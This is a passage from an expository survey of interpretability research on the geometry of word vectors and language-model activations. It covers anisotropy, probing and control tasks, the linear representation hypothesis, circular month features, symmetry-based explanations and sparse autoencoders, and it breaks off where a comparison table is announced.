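Researchers call word vectors anisotropic when they crowd into a narrow part of the space. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, looked for anisotropy in three early language models: the recurrent network ELMo and the transformers BERT and GPT-2. The contextual representations were anisotropic in every layer of all three. The vectors for two occurrences of the same word still had a higher cosine similarity than those for two different words, but the similarity between occurrences was much lower in the upper layers.

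In transformers, a few coordinates can produce most of the effect. In an invented model with three coordinates, the first is 5 for most words but 50 for the word that opens a text. In the middle of a text, *cat* is (5, 1, 2), *kitten* is (5, 2, 1) and *tax* is (5, −2, −1). At the start, *cat* is (50, 1, 2) and *tax* is (50, −2, −1).

| Pair | Cosine | Cosine without the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
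| *cat* and *kitten*, both in the middle | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| *cat* and *tax*, both in the middle | 0.70 | −0.80 |
| *cat* and *tax*, both at the start | 0.996 | −0.80 |
| *cat* at the start and *cat* in the middle | 0.93 | 1.00 |

In this example, only the last two coordinates encode meaning, and they place *cat* and *tax* on opposite sides. But at the start of a text, the two words are nearly identical by cosine similarity over all the coordinates, and more similar to each other than two occurrences of *cat* are.

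Real models behave much like this. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that such "rogue dimensions" respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, any two tokens in the first position had an average cosine above 0.99. Elsewhere the average was 0.623 for GPT-2 and 0.564 for RoBERTa. A cosine of 0.6 between two words is therefore unremarkable in GPT-2, though it would suggest a close relation in an evenly spread space.

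Comparing a cosine with the average for random pairs guards against that misreading, but it can't correct the ranking of which pairs are most similar. In the invented example, subtracting the average vector would not be enough either, because the first coordinate would still vary far more than the others. Dropping that coordinate, or rescaling every coordinate to vary by the same amount, would help.

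### Neighbours that change from run to run

Lists of neighbours also differ between training runs on the same text, even though they depend only on which cosines are largest, not on their exact values.

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured how much words' lists of nearest neighbours change. Their stability score, as *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) defines it, is the percentage overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in two spaces. If *frog* keeps six of its ten neighbours, its stability is 60%. In word2vec vectors trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text annotated with its grammar, words of medium frequency ranged from very stable to very unstable. Frequency could not explain the differences, so Wendlandt and colleagues fitted a regression that also considered properties such as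 a word's part of speech, its number of senses, the subject of the text and the training algorithm. *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019) argues that most such factors are themselves tied to frequency, directly or indirectly, since some parts of speech, for instance, are more common than others.

The choice of text matters too. *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2018) is about using word vectors to study a particular collection, as Kozlowski and colleagues did with books from different decades. Antoniak and Mimno found that small changes to the collection, sometimes just including or leaving out specific documents, could greatly alter the distances between neighbours, whichever algorithm they used. The problem was worse for small collections, which are often all a historian has.

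Their remedy is to train vectors on many bootstrap samples. For each sample, a program draws documents at random from the collection, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original. It then trains vectors on the sample and records the cosine of interest. The researcher reports the average of these cosines and can also see how widely they vary. Averaging the vectors instead would not work, since vectors from different runs may differ by a rotation. The procedure accounts for chance differences from sampling and random starts, but not for choices that are the same in every run, such as the size of the context window.

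Instability also affects the programs that use the vectors. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) measures this effect as the percentage of a classifier's predictions that change when researchers retrain it with a different set of vectors.

### Good similarity scores, poor tagging

By 2016, the usual way to compare sets of word vectors was to correlate the cosines between vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. These tests are fast and need few resources, and researchers hoped the results would also predict which vectors work best in applications. They discussed whether this was true at RepEval, the first workshop on evaluating vector representations, in Berlin that August.

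Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, trained nine sets of skip-gram vectors on 3.8 billion words, varying only the context window from 1 word on each side to 30. They scored each set on similarity tests, then used it in a small neural network that labelled parts of speech, short phrases, and names of people, places and organisations in sentences. They kept the vectors fixed to make differences between the sets easier to see.

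| Test | Window of 1 | Window of 5 | Window of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, WordSim-353 | 0.621 | 0.673 | 0.698 |
| Similarity, MEN | 0.671 | 0.704 | 0.724 |
| Similarity, SimLex-999 | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.271 |
| Parts of speech | 96.9% | 96.7% | 95.3% |
| Phrases | 91.4% | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| Names | 85.2% | 84.8% | 83.7% |

As the context window widened, scores on WordSim-353 and MEN rose while performance on all three applications fell. Six of the eight similarity tests in the main comparison ranked the vectors in roughly the reverse order of their performance in the applications, so using any of those six to choose vectors for these tasks would have been worse than choosing at random.

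SimLex-999 was the exception, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 1.00. Its raters had to separate words that mean nearly the same thing from words that merely belong together, such as *film* and *cinema*. In MEN, the near synonyms *stair* and *staircase* have a high rating, but so do *rain* and *storm*, which are not near synonyms. Wide windows group words by topic, which raises scores on most tests. Labelling parts of speech depends more on a word's grammatical role, which its immediate neighbours reveal.

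At the same workshop, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* that the field could not keep relying on such tests. *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021) lists their objections, including the neglect of words with several senses and the lack of checks for statistical significance.

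The near-perfect negative correlations in the window experiment overstate the problem because they come from nine versions of one method. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) made this criticism in *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* and compared 16 sets of vectors from several methods. They also found no similarity or analogy test that correlated highly with the three labelling tasks. But analogy scores tracked performance at judging whether a review is positive, and similarity scores tracked performance at translation. A similarity score can therefore help predict performance on some tasks but not others, and only a trial on the task itself can settle which. *Just Rank* (2022) proposed changing the similarity test to check only whether highly similar items come out close together, not how the vectors rank less similar pairs.

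### Reading grammar and geography from a vector

Probes seem to avoid the vagueness of similarity because each tests for one specific property. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers to predict a word's part of speech, case, gender, number or tense from its vector alone, in up to seven languages. Classifiers using skip-gram vectors predicted part of speech with 94.4% accuracy.

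He also worked out that a linear classifier assigns each class a single region of the space, with no holes or dents. The classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. At any point on the line between two vectors, each class's score is a weighted average of its scores at the two ends, with the same weights for every class. A class that scores highest at both ends therefore scores highest everywhere in between. If the probe is accurate, most nouns lie in one such region and most verbs in another.

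Köhn compared his results with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, as a lower baseline, and the accuracy of giving each word its own most frequent class, as an upper limit. He used the second figure as the limit because each word has only one vector, so *put* has the same vector in the present and past tense. The better vectors came close to this limit on every task.

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, trained classifiers on word2vec vectors for countries to predict facts about them from a public database, and tested the classifiers on countries left out of training. For numerical facts, they measured how far a country's predicted rank was from its true rank, as a share of the whole list. The typical error was 22%, compared with 35% for a baseline that always predicted the average.

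The probe predicted telephone calling codes surprisingly well, with an error of 12% against 27% for the baseline. News reports seldom discuss calling codes, but the codes follow geography. Those starting with 2 are mostly African, and those starting with 4 belong to western and northern Europe. The probe evidently picked up location. It did slightly worse than the baseline on the International Organization for Standardization's numerical country codes, which roughly follow the alphabet. A probe can therefore predict one property by detecting another that correlates with it.

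### Untrained networks that score well

The countries in the test were new to the classifier, so it could not succeed by memorising them. Probes for grammar, however, are usually tested on new sentences made of familiar words, so a probe that has memorised a tag for each word will do well.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed recurrent networks for parts of speech and for a finer set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They ran the same probes on a network with random weights, which scored only 3 points below the best trained network on parts of speech and 8 points below it on the finer labels.

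A random network can't have learned grammar, but it does mix information about neighbouring words into each vector. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of words and their labels. When they asked probes to name a neighbouring word instead, the random network beat every trained one. When they cut the labelling probe's training data to 1%, the random network did worse than all the trained networks, and worse even than giving each word its most frequent label. Comparing probes trained on different amounts of data is one way to separate learned grammar from memorised words.

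In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) studied networks that convert a whole sentence into one vector. They combined pre-trained word vectors using random weights and trained only a linear classifier on top. Over ten tasks, the best random method averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, a network trained on a large set of labelled sentence pairs. The same random method averaged 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train but was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors.

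Most of the accuracy came from the trained word vectors. Using more dimensions also helped, because it makes classes easier for a linear classifier to separate. A random projection from 300 dimensions to 4,096 raised accuracy at classifying questions from 81.5% to 88.8% without adding any information. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained network with a random one of the same size.

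### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Its control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If *dog* is assigned the adverb tag, every occurrence of *dog* in the data is labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

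| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network had almost no advantage on real tags but was far better at memorising random ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a similar network did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Shrinking the probe or giving it less data usually raised selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular safeguard at the time, but it did not reliably help.

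Selectivity also changed a comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. They reached 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, so the second layer seemed to add almost nothing. But selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on the grammatical information the model has derived.

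Critics doubted that the control task was a fair match. In real English, *love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model scored 74.5% on random tags. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, though another test had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a model's representations already contain the identity of each word, which is all the control task requires. A high control score may therefore reflect the representation as well as the power of the probe.

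The method has nevertheless lasted. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task of the same kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

### Information present and information used

Even a perfectly selective probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Researchers train the probe after the network has finished learning, and the probe can read any direction in the activations, including one the network may ignore. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the rest of the network computes 3*a* + 0*b*. If *b* is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, a probe can identify plurals without error, but changing *b* never alters the output. The information may be present because earlier layers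 passed it along from the input.

Static word vectors compute nothing themselves, so whether a property found in them is used depends on the program built on top of them. A language model has later layers, so researchers can test whether it uses a property by changing an activation and watching the output. Concept scrubbing, developed by Belrose and colleagues, tests this by erasing a property at every layer. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that recent linear probes and sparse autoencoders have the same weakness as older methods when researchers skip such tests. They trace the practice of checking probes by intervention back to 2018 work on recurrent language models.

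*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) combines interventions with controls. It takes activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and patches them, which means copying each one into another run of the model. A probe has to predict whether the patched run will succeed at the task. The labels therefore record an activation's effect on the model, unlike part-of-speech tags, which come from human annotators.

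Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The researchers score each probe by the chance that it ranks a successful activation above a failed one, and subtract the control probe's score. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the shuffled-label controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

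These margins are good evidence that the probes detect something besides position. They do not establish that the direction a probe found makes a patch succeed, because that direction could merely correlate with the real cause, as location correlates with calling codes. Testing this would require changing the activation along that direction alone and rerunning the model.

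## Do large language models have the same geometry as word vectors?

Researchers who probe or edit language models usually assume that a concept such as gender or tense corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and the first evidence for it came from word vectors. Language models and word vectors share much of their geometry, even though a language model's vectors change with the sentence. Word statistics explain part of the similarity.

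### Three claims under one name

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) pointed out that people use the hypothesis to mean three different things. The subspace claim, familiar from word vectors, is that *queen* minus *king*, *woman* minus *man* and all similar offsets are parallel. The measurement claim is that a linear probe can read the concept from the activations. The intervention claim is that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept and no other, for example by turning English output into French.

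One of these claims can hold without the others. Suppose every singular word has a first coordinate of 0. Making an animal word plural moves its vector by (1, 1), and making a tool word plural moves it by (1, −1). A probe that reads the first coordinate will identify every plural, yet the two offsets are at right angles. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same point about image models, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims.

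Park and colleagues proved that the claims are connected at a model's last layer. There each possible next word's score is the dot product of a context vector λ(*x*), which represents the text so far, and the word's output vector γ(*y*). The softmax then gives

$$\log\frac{P(queen\mid x)}{P(king\mid x)}=\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(queen)-\gamma(king)\big).$$

If all the male–female offsets are parallel, their common direction works as a probe. Its dot product with the context vector is proportional to the model's log-odds for *queen* over *king*, or *woman* over *man*, with a positive constant that can differ between pairs. A probe trained on examples may instead detect something correlated with the concept, as the probe for calling codes detected location.

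### An alternative to cosine similarity

The angle between two such directions is harder to interpret. If someone multiplies every output vector by an invertible matrix *A*, and every context vector by the inverse of *A*'s transpose, all the dot products stay the same, and so do all the predictions. The angles between output vectors can change completely. In an invented model, the male–female direction is (1, 0) and the English–French direction is (1, 1), so their cosine is 0.71. A context vector of (2, 3) gives dot products of 2 and 5. Now let

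$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The directions become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the context vector becomes (2, 5). The dot products are still 2 and 5, but the cosine between the directions is now 0. The training loss depends only on the predictions, so it is the same for both versions. Word2vec also has two sets of vectors, so they can be changed in the same way without changing its loss.

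Park and colleagues settled the choice with a principle about meaning. Language and gender can vary independently, as *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* show, so their directions should be at right angles. They also assumed that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French says little about whether it is male or female. From this they derived a replacement for the dot product, the causal inner product:

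$$\langle a,b\rangle_C=a^{T}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,b,$$

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This amounts to stretching the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions and then taking an ordinary dot product. ICA and LEACE begin with a similar stretch. The derivation leaves one free number per dimension, and the researchers set them all to 1 without a principled reason. The same matrix also converts an output direction into a vector to add to the context, which connects the subspace claim to the intervention claim.

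They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, 22 of them from the Bigger Analogy Test Set. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, each word pair's offset was much closer to the average of the other pairs' offsets than offsets between random words were. This control is weaker than the shuffling test for word2vec, which compares real pairs with mismatched pairs from the same relation. Countries and capitals passed here, but in word2vec their offsets were nearly as parallel when countries were paired with the wrong capitals.

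The intervention results are more persuasive. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was *king*. Adding a small multiple of the male–female vector made it *Queen*, and a larger multiple made it *queen*. The odds of *King* against *king* hardly changed, so the vector changed the word's gender with little effect on capitalisation.

Most pairs of concepts were also nearly at right angles under the new inner product. But *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this near-orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. The post also challenges *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park and others that gives a vector to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. Neither study covers a model's middle layers, where researchers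 do most of their probing and editing.

### From Poland to Warsaw by addition

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for something like an offset in the middle of a model's computation. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, and they applied the model's final scoring step to that vector after every layer. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, one example of a country and its capital and then asked for the capital of Poland. In the middle layers, the top-scoring word was *Poland*. At layer 19, the feedforward network, which transforms each token separately, added a vector that changed the top-scoring word to *Warsaw*.

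They then moved the vector from the Poland question into a meaningless repeating list, "table mug free China table mug free", where the natural next word is *China*. When they replaced the feedforward outputs in the last few layers with this vector, the model's top word became *Beijing*. Across all countries, the correct capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd on average and came first 21.3% of the time. A similar vector for capitalising a word brought the right answer to first place 53.5% of the time, and one for putting a verb in the past tense did so 7.8% of the time. Subtracting the capitalising vector turned capitals into lower case, as expected of a consistent offset.

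Merullo and colleagues used six more tasks to test which relations GPT-2 handles this way, but they checked only whether the question word and then the answer appeared in sequence across the layers. The sequence was absent when several inputs shared an answer, as with people and their nationalities, even though the model answered 73% of those questions correctly. They compare this with word vectors, whose offsets also fail on relations that are not one-to-one. The match is loose, since plurals are among the easiest relations for word2vec, but GPT-2 showed the sequence for them only some of the time. GPT-2 also showed the sequence for pairs such as *able* and *unable*, a kind of relation word2vec handles badly. In GPT-J, a larger model, only the capitalising vector had a strong effect.

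The mechanism also seems to be used for recalling facts rather than finding them in the prompt. The researchers removed 24 feedforward networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and asked it for the colour of an object in a list. Accuracy fell by 73 percentage points, to 1%, when the model had to capitalise a word that was lowercase in the list, but by only 17 points when it could copy the word unchanged.

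### Days and months on a circle

An offset moves a vector along a line, but some concepts do not fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and examined what each group represented. In one group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and in another, the months did.

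A representation with two coordinates may combine two separate concepts that occur together, as latitude and longitude might. Engels and colleagues therefore call a representation irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never active at the same time. A circle is irreducible because a point's position along one axis always restricts its position along the other.

To find out whether models use the circles, they asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and counted the correct answers:

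| Model | Days of the week | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

In Llama and Mistral, researchers moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, which is strong evidence that the models calculate with the circle. GPT-2 has the circles too, but its answers were about as accurate as guessing.

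These findings contradict the idea that every concept has a single direction, but they are consistent with a broader version of the hypothesis that allows a feature to occupy a plane, as a circle does. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in this broader sense. They found few other clear cases and were unsure whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Why the months form a circle

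Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the circle in word vectors as well as in language models, and derived it from a regularity in text. How often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and February co-occur about as much as November and December do.

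Four seasons are enough to show why this produces a circle. In this invented version of the table M*, which compares actual with chance co-occurrence, each entry depends only on how many steps apart two seasons are:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| spring | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| summer | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| autumn | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

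Word2vec fits vectors so that their dot products match the table. These vectors do, up to rounding: winter (0.84, 0, 0.32), spring (0, 0.84, −0.32), summer (−0.84, 0, 0.32) and autumn (0, −0.84, −0.32). The first two coordinates place the seasons around a circle. The third alternates between 0.32 and −0.32, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

The same thing happens with any cycle of evenly spaced words. If the entries depend only on the interval, the table's patterns are sine and cosine waves that go through one cycle a year, two cycles a year, and so on. With enough dimensions, the vector for month *m* is, up to a rotation and an overall scale,

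$$\Big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\;a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\;a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;\dots\Big).$$

The sizes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ depend on how fast co-occurrence falls as the interval grows. On Wikipedia it falls roughly exponentially, so the slowest wave is the strongest. A plot of the two strongest directions therefore shows a circle, and adding a third direction shows the saddle, which researchers call a Pringle.

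Because years do not repeat, the theory predicts that their vectors form an open, rippling curve, and Wikipedia vectors for 1700 to 2020 do. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, where Wikipedia's heavy coverage breaks the regular pattern. In the vectors for American states, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map. The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a date or a latitude from a vector. A few slow waves add up to a good approximation of a linear scale.

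Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word vectors from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. The predicted shapes matched well in both, but the theory usually got their absolute size wrong because it assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues. The real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Gemma's activations also reflected how the model splits text into tokens. Because it splits years into single digits, its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were similar.

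### Deleting the evidence

The study's abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment edited the counts instead. It set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to what chance would produce, which made every entry for a pair of months in the table zero. The 1,000-dimensional vectors computed from the edited table still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the deleted values.

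The information survives because many other words are seasonal. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* does the opposite. Adding ten such words to the months restored the circle, but adding the number words from *one* to *seventeen* did not. In Karkada and colleagues' mathematical model, the seasonal patterns grow stronger with every seasonal word in the vocabulary, while the edit affects only 144 cells. Gender analogies survive the deletion of their word pairs for the same reason.

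This test used only word vectors. Gemma's circle would plausibly survive too, but nobody can check that without training a language model on edited text.

### Chords and stars

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the result from intervals on a line or a grid to many other symmetries. A symmetry here is a way of exchanging words that leaves their co-occurrence table unchanged, such as replacing each month with the next. They proved that the symmetry determines which patterns can appear in the vectors, and the text determines how strong each one is.

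The musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposing all the chords by the same amount should leave the table roughly unchanged, and so should inverting them, which exchanges major and minor. A table with both symmetries built in accounted for 82% of the variation in the real one. The theory then predicts that major and minor chords lie on interleaved circles, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.98 with those in the chord vectors.

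ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, has the same structure, with a cosine of 0.91 to the prediction. That prediction was computed from ChordBERT's own vectors instead of from counts, so the match confirms the symmetry but doesn't show that it comes from the text.

Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported that language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found spherical harmonics, the spherical equivalent of sine and cosine waves, in five of seven models. Co-occurrence counts from four astronomy books also gave positions that resembled the real sky, with an average cosine of 0.55, a much rougher match than the one for chords. The text contained only 131,000 tokens, and the researchers had selected it for being like star guides.

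### Directions that shift with context

Symmetry can explain why a concept's representation has a certain geometry, but editing or probing the concept also requires that representation to be the same in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied this in *How are linear representations learned?* with two concepts, shape and colour. They subtracted a network's average activation for red circles from its average for red squares, did the same for blue, and took the cosine α between the two offsets. If shape has the same direction in both colours, α is 1. In a deep network trained on images of simple objects, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

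A low α harms probes. If a probe learns shape from red objects only, its error on blue objects is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{blue}\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $u_{blue}$ is the offset for blue objects, σ measures how widely individual blue objects scatter along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the fraction is 2, the error is about 2% when α is 1, 16% when α is 0.5, and 50% when α is 0.

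For a simple network with no nonlinear steps, they solved the training equations exactly. The final value of α is

$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

Here ν is the strength of whatever is specific to a combination of shape and colour, relative to the strength of shape alone, in the inputs ($\nu_x$) and in the desired outputs ($\nu_y$). If either is 0, the directions end up perfectly aligned. If both are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. Greater depth improved alignment, and nonlinear steps weakened it. Removing nonlinear steps from the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3 made probes transfer better to new contexts.

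The formula comes from a network that learns to give fixed answers, not one that predicts text. Its qualitative lesson still applies to word vectors, where the offsets for a regular inflection are similar but far from parallel.

### How the geometry forms during training

Word2vec learns the strongest patterns in its table first. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) argue that language models do something similar with a different table. This second table has a row for each word and a column for each context, which is all the text before the word to be predicted. A cell is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise, and each column's average is then subtracted from its cells. They show that training pushes the word and context vectors toward the singular value decomposition of this table. Latent semantic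 analysis applied the same decomposition to a table of words and documents.

In a small example with sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. But the argument holds only if there are at least as many dimensions as words, and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for 256,000 tokens.

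*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output vectors of Pythia, a family of open models, using copies saved throughout training. The vectors reorganised quickly, between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. During that period, linear probes became able to tell from a word's output vector whether the word belonged to a broad category such as animals.

At this stage, the rest of the model can encode distinctions that its output vectors do not yet express. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with *is* instead of *are*. When He and colleagues kept the context vector but scored it with the output vectors from the end of training, *are* scored higher than *is*, so the model had already encoded that the subject was plural. In small models that differed only in how fast the output vectors learned, faster learning closed the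 gap between what the model encoded and what its output vectors expressed sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

### What counts of word pairs leave out

The sentence about the keys also shows a limit of word statistics as an explanation. *Cabinet* is closer to the verb than *keys* is, so a model that relied on nearby words would choose *is*. To choose *are*, it has to identify which noun is the subject. Counts of word pairs do not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Language models keep track of order, and *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that they index facts in a text by order of mention.

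The table that Zhao and Thrampoulidis use has a column for each whole context, but their analysis lets each context have whatever vector fits best. A real model has to compute vectors for sentences it has never seen, which have no column in the table.

The word *May* shows how context can make a language model's geometry differ from that of word vectors. In word vectors, its use as a verb pulls it away from the circle of months, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the circle's plane. In Gemma, the same distortion appears when *May* is the entire prompt, and it persists through all the layers. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer until *May* lies between *April* and *June*. The theory based on co-occurrence predicts this final position, but not how the model moves the word there.

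## How far are sparse autoencoders the older sparse coding on new data?

Gemma's activation for *May* lies between those for *April* and *June*, but it must also encode the word's grammatical role, the topic and anything else that helps predict the next token. Since 2021, researchers have tried to split such activations into interpretable parts with sparse coding, which others had already applied to word vectors. The training objective is nearly the same, but the data, scale and tests are different. Several objections to this work had also been raised about word vectors.

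### More features than dimensions

In this literature, a feature is a property that a network represents as a direction in its activations. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, which leaves room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another. A model with more features than that must let some directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks small enough to inspect completely. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) sets out the equations. The network squeezes a list *f* of feature values into a shorter list *x*, then tries to recover the original:

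$$x = Wf,\qquad f'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}x+b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and training sets *W* and *b*.

The smallest case stores two features in one number. Let *W* be (1, −1) and *b* be 0, so that *x* is the first feature minus the second. If the features are (0.8, 0), then *x* is 0.8 and the network recovers (0.8, 0). If they are (0, 0.8), then *x* is −0.8 and the network recovers (0, 0.8). The ReLU is necessary because without it the first output would be (0.8, −0.8). The scheme fails only when both features are active. For example, if they are (0.8, 0.5), then *x* is 0.3 and the network outputs (0.3, 0).

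The benefit of sharing depends on how often both features are active at once. If each feature is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, independently of the other, both are active with probability *p*². The squared error is 2 when that happens, so the expected error is 2*p*². A network that stored only the first feature and always guessed the average for the second would have an expected error of *p*(1 − *p*). Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one third. At *p* = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 without.

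Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off in trained networks. When features were often active, one network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When features were active less often, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains that the step that suppresses small interference also shrinks the true values. It also cites a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth that can compute every task must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

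The toy networks show that superposition can arise from ordinary training. Elhage and colleagues said only that it may also occur in practice, and added that superposition "isn't a novel idea". Arora and colleagues had already described a word's senses as lying in "linear superposition" within its vector, and they used far more atoms than the vector had dimensions.

However, the two kinds of sum have different causes. A word's vector mixes its senses because training averages over all the word's contexts, and it would still mix them if the space had ten times as many dimensions. The clothing sense of *tie* has the same weight in that vector wherever the word appears, even in a report of a drawn match. In the toy networks, features overlap because there are too few dimensions, and their weights change with every input. When a language model processes a report of a drawn match, its clothing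 features can stay at zero. Arora and colleagues came close to this contextual version when they suggested that the topic at a typical point in a text combines three or four atoms.

### The objective, term by term

In both cases, someone who has only the summed vectors must work out which directions went into them, and sparsity is what narrows down the answer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder for this on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For an activation *x*, it computes the strength $f_i$ of each feature and adds up the features' directions $d_i$:

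$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Training sets the encoder weights $e_i$, the directions and the constants to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2.$$

The table compares this with the objective that Faruqui and colleagues used on word vectors in 2015.

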